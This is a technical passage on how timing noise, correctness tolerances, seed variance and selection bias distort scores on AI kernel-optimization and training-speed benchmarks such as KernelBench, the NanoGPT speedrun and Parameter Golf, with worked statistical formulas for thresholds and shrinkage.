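METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (February 2025) re-evaluated KernelBench with stronger agents. METR, an organization that tests the capabilities of AI systems, removed 45 of the 250 tasks as unsuitable, added 14 newer ones, and ran them all on an NVIDIA H100. Its agent made 300 attempts per task with most models and 40 with the more expensive o1. Eight attempts ran in parallel, and each started from the reference code or an earlier solution, which the agent sampled according to speedup.

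METR counted a task as sped up only if the speedup exceeded two percent, because a lower threshold might capture noise. By this count, each agent sped up between 69 and 95 percent of the tasks.

A two-percent margin is sensible for a single measurement at τ = 1 percent, but it is too small for the best of 300 attempts. If every attempt were correct, exactly as fast as the reference and independently timed, at least one would pass 99.9 percent of the time. This is close to a worst case, since many of a real agent's attempts are wrong or slow. A five-percent threshold is safer. At τ = 1 percent, 300 attempts with no real gain would produce a pass on about one in 6,000 tasks. At τ = 2 percent, they would do so on 89 percent of tasks, so the margin has to be based on measured noise.

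METR's main result doesn't depend on such margins. Using the best solution from any of its agents for each task, METR found a speedup above five percent on 93 percent of tasks and an average speedup of 2.01x. If most of the gains had been noise of a few percent, the average would have stayed close to 1x.

A developer who knows τ can choose a threshold that allows for the number of tries. If τ is 1 percent and the errors are independent and normally distributed, keeping the chance of a false pass at 5 percent per task requires a threshold of 1.017 for one try, 1.026 for ten, 1.033 for a hundred and 1.036 for 300. The threshold rises slowly because large errors are rare in a normal distribution. It would have to rise faster for real timings, which have longer tails.

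### Curves, higher thresholds and averages

Researchers can report fast_p at many thresholds instead of one. Ouyang and colleagues plot it as a curve, and *AutoKernel* (2026), which presents an agent that runs 50 to 300 experiments per problem, reports it at seven thresholds from 1 to 5. If fast_p drops steeply just above a threshold of 1, noise could explain the gains of many kernels counted at that threshold. *PTXBench* (2026), which tests kernels written with NVIDIA's low-level PTX instructions, draws its curves over all of a model's attempts instead of over tasks. It repeats each experiment with three prompt wordings and shades the range between the lowest and highest results to show how much the curve varies.

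A curve also separates models that tie at one threshold. On Accelerate Bench, the set of 32 scientific programs described in the section on systematic errors, Liu and colleagues count the programs that run at least 1.25 times as fast as the baseline. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, both reach this speedup on 24 programs. At a threshold of 2, GPT-6 Astra passes on 17 and GPT-6.1 Terra on 8.

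Timing errors of a few percent rarely push an unimproved program above the 1.25 speedup threshold. But a threshold that high is useless for judging small gains, because a program with a solid ten-percent gain counts the same as one with none. In this evaluation, 126 of the 472 correct programs fell below it.

Cui, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *HPC-Bench*, combine a threshold with a fixed number of tries. Their benchmark has 114 workloads from scientific and other demanding computing. A model writes N candidates for each workload, of which c are correct and reach a speedup of at least p. Fast@k is the probability that a random draw of k candidates contains at least one of those c:

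Fast@k = 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. With ten candidates, two successes and k = 3, Fast@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. This estimate of what three tries would achieve uses all ten candidates, so it varies less than an estimate from only three. It doesn't correct for the greater chance, with more tries, that noise alone pushes a candidate over the speedup threshold.

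On ordinary single-threaded CPU code, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered Fast@3 from 0.72 to 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.69 to 0.17 for GPT-5.1. The scores at 1.0 are hard to interpret because a model that returned the original code ten times would have an expected Fast@3 of 3/4, slightly above the best model's score, if only random noise separated its readings from a single baseline reading. The scores at 1.5 are better evidence of real improvements. Cui and colleagues count a speedup that equals the threshold, whereas KernelBench requires it to be greater. This makes no difference when timings are precise, but if a script rounds short runtimes, a candidate and a baseline can both be recorded as 0.013 milliseconds, and at a threshold of 1.0 that tie is a success under Cui and colleagues' rule but not under KernelBench's.

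The geometric mean speedup has no cutoff. It's the exponential of the average log speedup, so a kernel measured at 1.001 and one measured at 0.999 contribute almost the same. Independent timing errors also average out, so with τ = 1 percent on each of 100 tasks, the standard error from timing is 0.1 percent.

A single large error can affect the whole geometric mean. One false 100x speedup among 100 tasks raises it by 4.7 percent, but raises fast_1 by at most one percentage point. The geometric mean also depends on how the benchmark counts failed tasks. If it includes only correct candidates, a model can improve its score by failing tasks where its code would have been slow. The geometric mean is therefore easier to interpret when reported with the share of correct candidates and a fast_p curve.

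### Scores with a floor at "no gain"

Some benchmarks avoid a pass mark but treat every slowdown as "no gain". METR uses the reference code whenever all attempts are slower, so no task's speedup falls below 1. Accelerate Bench gives a correct program the share of the baseline's runtime that it saves, and zero if it saves nothing:

reward = max(0, 1 − candidate runtime/baseline runtime)

Counting a slowdown as zero gain is reasonable, since users can keep the original program. But this floor removes negative measurement errors and keeps positive ones. If an unchanged program measures two percent faster on one task and two percent slower on another, its average gain is zero without the floor and one percent with it.

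For a program with no true gain and a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, the average reward is

∫₀^∞ x × (1/(σ√(2π))) × e^(−x²/(2σ²)) dx = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

A measurement error of 1 percent thus produces an average reward of 0.4 percent. Adding more tasks doesn't reduce this average, because no task's reward can be negative.

The unmodified programs on Accelerate Bench show the effect. Of the 32 controls, 14 measured slightly faster than their own baselines, and the average reward across all 32 was 0.40 percent. Without the floor, the same measurements would average about −0.7 percent, because a few controls measured much slower. The average reward matches the formula with σ = 1 percent, although the formula assumes normally distributed errors and these have a long tail of slow measurements.

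An upward bias of 0.4 percentage points from measurement noise hardly matters on a benchmark where scores range from 25.5 to 67.4 percent, but it would matter for a system that claims an average gain of one percent. The bias is also smaller for a program with a large real gain, because errors rarely push its measured gain down to the floor and so mostly cancel.

Cui and colleagues handle failures differently in a second score, Speedup@k, which averages each workload's best speedup among k candidates. If no candidate reaches the threshold, the workload contributes 0 instead of 1. With a threshold of 1.0, a small timing error that moves the best measured speedup from 0.999 to 1.001 raises the workload's contribution from 0 to 1.001.

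### Correctness tolerances as a second threshold

A candidate also has to pass a correctness check, which usually has its own threshold. Computers round the result of almost every operation on decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Fast kernels often change the order, so the evaluator has to accept small deviations from the reference.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) allow a deviation of 0.001 plus 0.001 times the reference value for 32-bit numbers. They estimate that rounding alone can cause errors of about 0.0006 in large sums, so a tolerance of 0.0001 would reject some correct kernels. METR's evaluation allowed an absolute error of 0.01. *AKG kernel Agent* (2025), a system that writes kernels for several kinds of processors, passes a kernel if the share of output values with an error above a threshold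 t is at most t. If t is 0.01, one percent of the values can be wrong by any amount, which is about 168,000 values in a 4096 × 4096 matrix.

Calculating with fewer digits is often faster, so loosening the tolerance can turn a rejected kernel into a successful one with a large speedup. In extreme cases, the check tests almost nothing. METR removed tasks whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, where a kernel that returns only zeros would pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) identifies KernelBench tasks whose output hardly depends on the input. One task subtracts 2 from each value and replaces negative results with zero, which gives only zeros when the inputs lie between 0 and 1.

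A program whose error is close to the tolerance can pass one evaluation and fail the next, because the inputs often change between evaluations. Liu and colleagues judged 173 finished programs from two AI agents twice more with the same checks, and ten of the verdicts changed. In seven cases the output was within the tolerance once and outside it once, and in the other three the program failed to run once. A failure affects the score far more than an ordinary timing error does. If a program that runs twice as fast as the baseline fails, its reward falls from 0.5 to 0, which lowers the agent's score across 32 tasks by 1.6 points.

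Repeating the check would expose a borderline program, but the check can miss a much larger error if its inputs always come from the same range. Zhang and colleagues describe a kernel written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that calculates a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. When those two numbers are nearly equal, the subtraction can lose most of the accurate digits. On the standard inputs between 0 and 1, the error was below 0.0001. When they multiplied the inputs by 3, it rose to 0.236, more than 200 times the basic tolerance.

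### KernelBench-Verified

KernelBench-Verified, which Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford released in July 2026, changes both the baseline and the correctness check. The original baseline multiplies matrices in full 32-bit precision. The new one uses TF32, a faster mode on recent NVIDIA GPUs that rounds the inputs to fewer digits and that PyTorch users can turn on with one line of code. This makes the baseline more than 1.5 times as fast on 24 percent of the problems, so the original comparison had an error much larger than a two-percent margin could cover.

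The new correctness check runs each kernel on the standard inputs and on three hidden variations, which multiply those inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. A kernel that fails on any of them counts as incorrect. The negated inputs catch most failures, including deliberate shortcuts that work only on positive numbers. Zhang and colleagues also excluded three Level 2 problems whose correct output is always zero, and began recording memory use. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28 percent needed more memory than PyTorch.

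They tested seven models on an NVIDIA H200, with five attempts per problem. Under the old rules, the fastest correct kernels by GPT-5.5 had a geometric mean speedup of 1.43. Under the new ones it was 0.88, the highest of any model. The two changes matter on different kinds of tasks:

| GPT-5.5, geometric mean speedup | Old rules | After one change | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.37 | 1.17 (hidden inputs) | 0.90 |
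| Level 2 | 1.67 | 0.88 (TF32 baseline) | 0.85 |

The drop on Level 2 comes almost entirely from the baseline, because matrix multiplications and convolutions dominate those tasks. But 0.88 may understate what the model can do. Zhang and colleagues replaced the baseline timings without generating new kernels, and they acknowledge that this penalizes candidates that call NVIDIA's library for the multiplication. Those candidates may still run in full precision while the baseline uses TF32.

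One of their examples, a kernel that fuses the four steps after a multiplication, fits this explanation. Its speedup was 0.21, so it took almost five times as long as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues say that the multiplication dominates the runtime and that fusing the rest saves little. That explains why the kernel wasn't faster, but not why it was so much slower. Doing the multiplication in full precision might explain the slowdown.

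They also repeated the evaluation in BF16, a two-byte format for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, and GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on Level 2. With faster multiplication, the memory traffic that fusion saves accounts for more of the total runtime, so results in the two formats aren't directly comparable. But the result shows that the model can write kernels that beat an accelerated baseline.

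KernelBench-Verified kept the speedup threshold of 1 and calls its share of fast kernels Fast@1. It averages ten timings per kernel and counts the best of five attempts. A correct kernel exactly as fast as PyTorch would therefore pass 83 percent of the time if all five attempts shared one baseline measurement, and 97 percent if each had its own. GPT-5.5 scored 53.0 percent on Fast@1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4 percent, a difference of four tasks out of 247. Their geometric mean speedups, 0.88 and 0.80, are further apart.

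The two measures can also rank results in opposite order. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 64.9 percent of Level 2 tasks and only 32 percent of Level 3 tasks, but its geometric mean was lower on Level 2 (0.85 compared with 0.92) because its slow kernels there trailed PyTorch by more.

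## Scores that depend on random seeds and test instances

Some scores would be noisy even if every timing were perfect, because they depend on the heuristic's seed and on which instances the evaluator draws. A developer can reduce both kinds of noise with more runs, but has to decide whether to use them for new seeds or new instances.

### Seed variance and instance variance

Suppose a delivery company tests a routing heuristic. Its score on instance i with seed j is

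score = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all the instances and seeds the company cares about, aᵢ is the effect of instance i being easier or harder than average, and eᵢⱼ is the luck of the seed. Let σ_I be the standard deviation of the instance effects and σ_S the standard deviation between seeds on the same instance. The average over m instances with r seeds each then has a standard error of

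√(σ_I²/m + σ_S²/(m × r))

Extra seeds shrink only the second term, while extra instances shrink both, as with timings and the processes that contain them. The next table shows five ways to divide 100 runs between instances and seeds, using invented values of 10 points for σ_I and 4 points for σ_S.

| Instances | Seeds per instance | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.47 |
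| 20 | 5 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.19 |
| 1 | 100 | 10.01 |

For a fixed number of runs, the second term is the same in every row, so running one seed on each of as many instances as possible always gives the most precise estimate. Birattari (2004) proved this in *On the Estimation of the Expected Performance of a Metaheuristic on a Class of Instances*.

Extra seeds are useful when instances are scarce or hard to prepare. The developer also needs them if the claim concerns only particular instances, such as ten famous routing problems. The instance term then disappears, because the claim doesn't extend beyond those ten. With one seed per instance, the developer can't separate seed variance from instance variance. Running some instances with two seeds solves this, since half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the seed variance, σ_S².

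Some scripts always use the same seed to avoid seed noise. This makes the score repeatable, but it is still a single sample from the scores that different seeds would give. A candidate that beats the baseline with seed 42 may lose to it with seed 43.

### Common instances and common seeds

To compare two heuristics, a developer should run both on the same instances and average the differences, as in a paired test. The difficulty of each instance then mostly cancels, but a candidate may still help more on some instances than on others. If this variation has a standard deviation of σ_D, the standard error of the average difference is

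√(σ_D²/m + 2σ_S²/(m × r))

With σ_D at 2 points and both heuristics run on the same 100 instances with one seed each, the standard error is 0.60 points. If each heuristic ran on its own 100 instances, the standard error would be 1.52 points, and the developer would need more than six times as many instances to reduce it to 0.60.

Most of the remaining noise comes from the seeds. Sharing those as well reduces the noise when the same random number has the same effect on both heuristics. In a simulated warehouse, for example, the seed might determine when orders arrive, so both heuristics are tested on the same busy hour.

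Sharing a seed often fails to help when the random numbers drive the heuristic's own search. Suppose both heuristics start from the same route and randomly propose changes, but the candidate draws one more random number per step. From the second step on, the two programs use different numbers for the same decisions, so sharing a seed has about the same effect as using two unrelated seeds. Even without the extra draw, a single proposal that one program accepts and the other rejects can send the searches in different directions. Under a time limit, the number of steps also depends on the speed of the machine, so the seed no longer fixes the result.

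Developers can keep part of the benefit of common seeds by using one random generator for the simulated world and another for the heuristic. They should also check the correlation between the two programs' seed effects. When it is near zero, common seeds, like paired timings, don't reduce the number of runs needed, and when it is negative, they make the comparison noisier.

### The mean or the best of several runs

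Researchers who test randomized heuristics disagree about whether to report the average of several runs or the best one. Those who favor the best argue that a user with a difficult problem will run the heuristic many times and keep the best solution, so the average describes a result nobody uses.

Birattari and Dorigo (2007) reject this argument in *How to Assess and Report the Performance of a Stochastic Algorithm on a Benchmark Problem*. A user who runs a heuristic ten times and keeps the best solution is using a different heuristic, one that restarts ten times. The result of this restarting heuristic also varies, and the best of ten runs is a single observation of that result. Researchers who want to evaluate the restarting heuristic should estimate its average result and compare it with other ways of using the same computing time, such as one run ten times as long.

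Ranking heuristics by their best run instead of their average can change the winner. Suppose heuristic A scores 100 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and heuristic B scores 99 with a standard deviation of 3. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs averages 101.5 for A and 103.6 for B. B is the better choice for a planner who can run it ten times overnight, but A is better for a dispatcher who needs one route immediately.

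A researcher can estimate the average best of k runs from a larger set of n runs without repeating the whole experiment. After sorting the scores from lowest to highest, the estimate is

Σ xᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k)

where xᵢ is the i-th score. For scores of 90, 92, 93, 95 and 100, the mean is 94, the estimated best of two runs is 96.3, and the best of all five is 100. Reporting only the 100 would hide how many runs it took.

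Speed contests with an accuracy requirement have the same issue. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, an entrant asked the organizer of a contest for fine-tuning language models how three runs determine the record time. Using the fastest run would reward lucky timing, even if all three met the accuracy target. The organizer answered that the record is the mean of the three times.

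It is right to report the best run for a circle packing, because the packing is valid however many attempts it took. The dispute is over using the best run to support claims about the method.

### Hooker's case against competitive testing

Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics: We Have It All Wrong*, objects to evaluating heuristics by competition. The results also depend on how skilled each heuristic's programmers were and how long they spent tuning it. Researchers reuse the same few benchmark problems, so they gradually adapt their heuristics to them. Even a fair comparison shows only which heuristic performed better, not why.

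Hooker wants controlled experiments that change one feature of a heuristic or a problem and test a prediction about the effect. *Branching Rules for Satisfiability*, which he published with Vinay the same year, is an example. The satisfiability problem is to find true or false values for variables that make a logical formula true, and a branching rule decides which variable to fix next. One successful rule was supposed to work because it chose the branch most likely to contain a solution. Experiments contradicted this explanation and supported another, that the rule produces simpler subproblems. The new explanation led to better rules.

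These criticisms apply especially to small gains, because a few more hours of tuning can easily improve a score by two percent. But a delivery company choosing between two finished programs needs a comparison on its own kind of problem, not a controlled experiment. An explanation of the result mainly helps to predict whether it will hold on other problems.

### Harmless changes in integer-programming solvers

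A program can also behave like a randomized heuristic without drawing any random numbers. Integer-programming solvers find the best solution to a set of linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. They first solve the problem without the whole-number requirement, then split it into cases, such as x ≤ 3 and x ≥ 4, and repeat.

*Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming* (Lodi and Tramontani, 2013) describes how changes that should be irrelevant, such as listing the constraints in another order, can greatly alter a solver's runtime. The reordered problem has the same solutions, but a solver constantly chooses between options that look equally good, and the order of the input often breaks the tie. A different early choice leads the solver to different cases later, which may make the search many times longer or shorter. Rounding errors, which differ between computers,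 can have the same effect.

A developer can treat each reordering as a seed, and many solvers also accept a seed that perturbs such choices directly. The variation is often far larger than timing noise. Suppose reordering changes the logarithm of the runtime with a standard deviation of 0.5, a factor of about 1.65. If two equally fast solver versions are each run once on 100 problems, the average speedup then has a standard error of about 7 percent. Detecting a two-percent gain takes about 7,750 pairs of runs, by the sample-size formula in the section on statistical tests.

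Choosing test problems because one version was slow on them biases the comparison against that version. Suppose each problem takes 50 or 200 seconds with equal probability, depending on the order of its constraints, and a developer tests a new version only on problems that took the old one more than 100 seconds. The old version took 200 seconds on every selected problem. An equally fast new version averages 125 seconds, so it appears to be 1.6 times as fast. Keeping every problem on which either version took more than 100 seconds treats both the same.

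### Combining scores from many instances

After running two heuristics on the same instances, the developer has to combine the results, and common methods for doing this can produce different winners. The scores in this example are invented, and lower is better.

| Instance | Cost with A | Cost with B | Relative score of A | Relative score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 16 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
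| Medium | 100 | 101 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Large | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Total | 1,120 | 1,127 | 2.800 | 2.980 |

Heuristic A has the lower total cost and, because it wins two of the three instances, the better average rank. Heuristic B has the higher relative score, which is the best cost on an instance divided by the heuristic's cost. Large instances have the most weight in the total, the size of a win doesn't affect the rank, and a 20-percent saving counts equally on every instance in the relative score.

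Relative scores also depend on which other programs are entered. Suppose a third heuristic solves the small instance at a cost of 1 and does badly on the others. The relative scores on the small instance drop to 0.050 for A and 0.063 for B, and A now leads by 2.050 to 2.043 although neither program has changed. The geometric mean of the cost ratios between A and B puts B ahead by about 7 percent regardless of the other entries, but it doesn't work if a cost is zero.

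Each heuristic contest on AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site, sets one optimization problem and runs the contestants' programs on hidden instances. Some contests add up the raw scores, while others compare each score with the best one on that instance. A contestant can therefore gain more from rare, difficult instances in one contest than in another.

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turns 40 problems from these contests into a benchmark for AI systems. It ranks a program's score among those of the human contestants and converts the rank into a "performance" value on AtCoder's rating scale, so that results from different problems can be averaged. The effect of a small gain therefore depends on how close together the contestants' scores are. A one percent higher score might move a program past a hundred people in a crowded part of the ranking but past nobody at the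 top.

The choice of problems also adds sampling noise. ALE-Agent, the system presented with ALE-Bench, placed 154th in one live contest in 2025 and 21st in the next. If a system's performance varies between problems with a standard deviation of 400 points, its average over 40 problems has a standard error of about 63 points, which more test instances per problem would not reduce.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

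In the NanoGPT speedrun, a noisy score determines whether a result counts. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) challenged contestants to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better. METR (2026) counted 77 records by March 2026, which had reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

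Each run of the same training code ends with a slightly different loss, so a contestant could stop training a little too early and still get under 3.28 by luck. The rules of November 2024, preserved in BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, only advised contestants to aim for 3.278. By February 2025, Jordan required enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the mean loss is at most 3.28. The rules from late 2025, copied in snimu's *Modded-NanoGPT*, keep this test but waive it for changes that only speed up the code without altering the training method. The rules set no minimum improvement in time.

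A record from May 2026 shows how the test works. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) added a small correction to the model's attention layers and used the improvement to shorten training by 30 steps. The official time fell from about 81.8 to 81.2 seconds, a speedup of roughly 0.7%. The table gives the test results on eight H200 GPUs, with ten runs per version.

| Version | Steps | Mean time, in seconds | Mean loss | Standard deviation of loss |
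|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old record | 1,440 | 80.400 | 3.27941 | 0.00145 |
| Old record, shortened | 1,410 | 78.760 | 3.28316 | 0.00093 |
| New record | 1,410 | 79.846 | 3.27865 | 0.00105 |

The new version's mean loss is 0.00135 below the target. Its standard error is 0.00105/√10, or 0.00033, which gives a t of 4.07 and a one-sided p-value of 0.0014, so the record meets the rule. Eleven further runs on H100s had a mean loss of 3.27890 and a standard deviation of 0.00118, which gives a p-value of about 0.006.

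djdumpling also reports 0.0014, but as the result of Welch's test for an improvement over the old record's loss. That comparison gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.10, so it doesn't show that the new record has a lower loss than the old one. It doesn't need to, because the aim was to reach the same target sooner. The evidence for the correction itself is much stronger. At 1,410 steps, it lowered the mean loss by 0.0045, about ten standard errors. The saving of 0.55 seconds is also more than seven standard errors.

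In the shortened version, cutting 30 steps raised the loss by 0.00375 and saved 1.64 seconds. At that rate, a loss difference of 0.00145, which is one standard deviation between runs of the old record, corresponds to about 12 steps, or 0.63 seconds. This is more than the new record's entire gain, so judging each version by a single run would have left the result largely to chance.

The rule also favors contestants who can afford more runs. With a standard deviation of 0.0013, ten runs must average 3.27884 or less to pass, while forty need only average 3.2795 or less. The difference equals about five steps, or 0.3 seconds. The old record's ten runs on H200s have a p-value of about 0.12, so they would not have passed by themselves.

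Waiving the test has already let an error through. Records 22 to 25 changed only how the code ran, so nobody had to test their loss. The holder of record 24 later found that records 23 and 24, and very probably 22 and 25, averaged 3.281. According to snimu's copy, Jordan attributed this to a change in number formats made while retiming record 21, and let the records stand. If that is right, the same error affected all four records and the retimed baseline, so the gains between them may still be real. But records 23 and 24 each improved the time by only about 0.4 percent, while an excess loss of 0.001 corresponds to about half a percent of the time in the 2026 code.

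A separate track of the speedrun counts training steps instead of seconds. The count is exact, but the seed still affects whether a run reaches the target by a given step. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that made about 10,000 runs and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a gain of two percent. Results on this track must also pass a statistical test to prevent "seed hacking", which means rerunning a program until a lucky seed succeeds.

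### Parameter Golf's minimum margin

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest scored models by their loss. Contestants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a model that, together with its code, fit into 16 megabytes. According to *record submissions*, part of Mintlify's online guide to the contest, a new record has to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, the unit of a loss calculated with natural logarithms. Mintlify explains elsewhere that the p < 0.01 test applies to that margin, so showing that the gain is above zero isn't enough. The speedrun tests against a fixed target instead and accepts any gain in time.

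*SP8192 + GPTQ Embeddings + Depth Recurrence + MuonEq-R + SDClip* (kevclark, 2026), a record submitted in April, reports losses of 2.80405, 2.80691, 2.80170, 2.80407 and 2.80467 nats per token for its five seeds. The mean is 2.80428, the standard deviation 0.00186 and the standard error 0.00083. If the old record's loss is treated as exact and the scatter is this large, the measured gain must be about 0.0081 nats over five runs, or about 0.0125 over three, to establish a gain of 0.005.

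The leaderboard uses bits per byte (BPB), which allows comparisons between models that divide text into tokens differently. Mintlify converts 0.005 nats to roughly 0.0072 BPB, but that figure appears to be in bits per token. A token in kevclark's test covers about 3.73 bytes, so the 0.005-nat margin is about 0.0019 BPB.

kevclark's mean was 1.0856 BPB. Maine, in *parameter golf experiment lab*, lists the accepted record in April as 1.1147, and the gain over that score exceeds either version of the margin by more than 60 standard errors. Maine also lists a pending submission at 1.0925. Against that score, the gain would be 0.0069 BPB, which clears a margin of 0.0019 easily and misses one of 0.0072.

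The organizers seem to have applied the rule less strictly later on. *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard*, a proposed update by cocohearts, describes six entries as a "p<0.25 accepted chain". If that p-value refers to any gain above zero, a submission with no gain would pass a quarter of the time. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* says the company independently reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard and verified that each was a record when submitted. Reproduction guards against faked or broken results, but a rerun with a slightly better mean than the old record doesn't establish that the gain meets the 0.005-nat margin.

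*Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows* (cocohearts, 2026) added four records after an earlier entry had reached 1.06108 BPB, and the last of the four scored 1.05651. The total gain of 0.0046 BPB suggests that at most two of them improved on the previous record by 0.0019 BPB or more.

Other contestants questioned how the last record was obtained, because its author had filed six versions minutes before the deadline, finished testing afterwards and withdrew five. One contestant called this selection after the fact. The author replied that three of the five relied on an earlier result that others could not reproduce, that the other two included a setting that made the score worse, and that six planned versions were too few for noise alone to produce a winner. If six equally good versions each had three runs with a standard deviation of 0.0009 BPB, the best average would look about 0.0007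 BPB better than it was, roughly a third of the required margin.

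## Choosing the best of many noisy candidates

The last Parameter Golf record was chosen from six versions. An AI agent that optimizes kernels may choose from hundreds, timing each one and reporting the fastest. Even if the measurements don't favor any version in advance, the winner's result probably overstates its performance, because a version is more likely to come first when its measurement error is in its favor. This overstatement is called selection bias.

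### How far the best score exceeds the truth

Suppose k candidates are all exactly as fast as the baseline, and each measured gain has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The probability that all k errors are below x standard deviations is Φ(x)^k. The largest error therefore averages e_k × σ, where

e_k = ∫ x × k × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and the integral runs over all values of x.

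| Candidates | e_k | Apparent gain of the best at σ = 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.8% |
| 300 | 2.88 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.3% |

METR's evaluation used 300 attempts per task. At this noise level, the best of 300 candidates would look two percent faster even if none was actually faster.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. A manager who always picks the project with the highest estimated value will on average be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. For three equally good projects, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations, as in the table.

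The bias is smaller when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give the expected disappointment as 0.54 standard deviations when the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error.) So a kernel twice as fast as its rivals has almost no selection bias, while candidates within a percent of each other can have nearly as much as if they were equally fast.

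The candidate with the top score can still be the right choice. In the first of those two cases, it is the best option 73 percent of the time. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem lies in the overly optimistic estimate, not the decision.

The table's assumptions rarely hold exactly. If all candidates share one baseline reading, an error in that reading shifts every score equally and doesn't affect which one wins. If the baseline and the candidate contribute equally to σ, sharing the baseline reduces the selection bias by a factor of √2, to 1.2 percent for a hundred candidates at σ = 0.7 percent, although the baseline's own error remains. If some candidates are noisier than others, the search tends to favor those with the most erratic timings, because they are the most likely to come first among equally fast candidates.

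### Shrinking a measured gain

In practice some candidates are truly faster than others. Suppose their true gains are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation ω, and the measurement errors are normal, independent of the true gains, and have standard deviation σ. Then

expected true gain = measured gain × ω²/(ω² + σ²)

The fraction is the share of the variance in measured gains that comes from real differences. With ω at 0.5 percent and σ at 1 percent, it is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. A candidate with a measured gain of 2 percent therefore has an expected true gain of 0.4 percent. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. The true gain is still uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.45 percent, so the candidate has about an 81 percent chance of being faster than the baseline but almost no chance of being at least 2 percent faster.

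Under these assumptions, the formula needs no extra correction for the number of candidates. Trying more of them raises the best measured gain, and the formula shrinks that gain by the same factor. For the best of k candidates, Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, gives an expected true gain of

e_k × ω²/√(ω² + σ²)

With the same ω and σ, the candidate that measures fastest out of a hundred will show an average gain of 2.8 percent, but its true gain will average only 0.56 percent. A developer who can take four times as many measurements could use them to test 400 candidates, which raises the expected true gain to 0.66 percent. Measuring each of the original hundred four times instead halves σ and raises the expected true gain to 0.89 percent, so repeating measurements helps more here than generating more candidates.

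If the average candidate has a true gain of μ instead of zero, the expected true gain is

μ + (measured gain − μ) × ω²/(ω² + σ²)

When the average rewrite makes a program 1 percent slower, a candidate that measures 2 percent faster can be expected to be 0.4 percent slower, so the developer should only accept candidates that measure more than 4 percent faster.

Harmful rewrites can be very common. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions into categories. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 percent of new versions improved on the current one. They also estimated the shrinkage factor from a run's own data and applied it to each winner's lead over the average candidate in its round. With 16 test questions, the average lead after shrinkage was within 0.6 percentage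 points of the lead on unseen questions, compared with a gap of 5.0 points without shrinkage.

A developer can estimate ω² by subtracting the noise variance σ², estimated from repeated measurements of the same program, from the variance of the measured gains across candidates. The result is sensitive to errors in σ. If the measured gains have a standard deviation of 1.12 percent, a σ of 1 percent implies an ω of 0.5 percent. If σ is really 1.05 percent, ω drops to 0.38 percent, and the expected true gain for a measured gain of 2 percent drops from 0.4 to 0.24 percent.

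The normal distribution can also be the wrong model for true gains. Most rewrites of a kernel may have no effect on its speed, while one in a hundred uses a better algorithm and runs 30 percent faster. With ω at 0.5 percent, the formula would shrink that gain to 6 percent, although noise of 1 percent can't produce a gain that large. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) avoids this by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor, so an exceptional result can shrink less than an ordinary one.

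### Searches that build on the current best

Many automated systems keep the best program found so far, modify it, and replace it when a new version scores higher. Selection bias then affects both which programs the search builds on and the final reported result.

Some systems measure each program once and store the score. Suppose a search has tried a hundred programs that are all as fast as the baseline, with measurement noise of 0.7 percent. The best stored score will overstate that program's true speed by about 1.8 percent. A new program that is truly one percent faster has only about a 14 percent chance of beating that score, so the search will probably discard a real improvement. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) describes how a search can get stuck this way for a long time, because every new version looks worse than a parent with a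 lucky score.

Measuring the original baseline only once causes a similar problem. A reading that is too fast hides real gains, and a reading that is one percent too slow gives every candidate a false gain of one percent.

The alternative is to remeasure the current best for every comparison. The program that is one percent faster then wins 84 percent of the time. But a program that is one percent slower wins 16 percent of the time, and each comparison needs two measurements instead of one.

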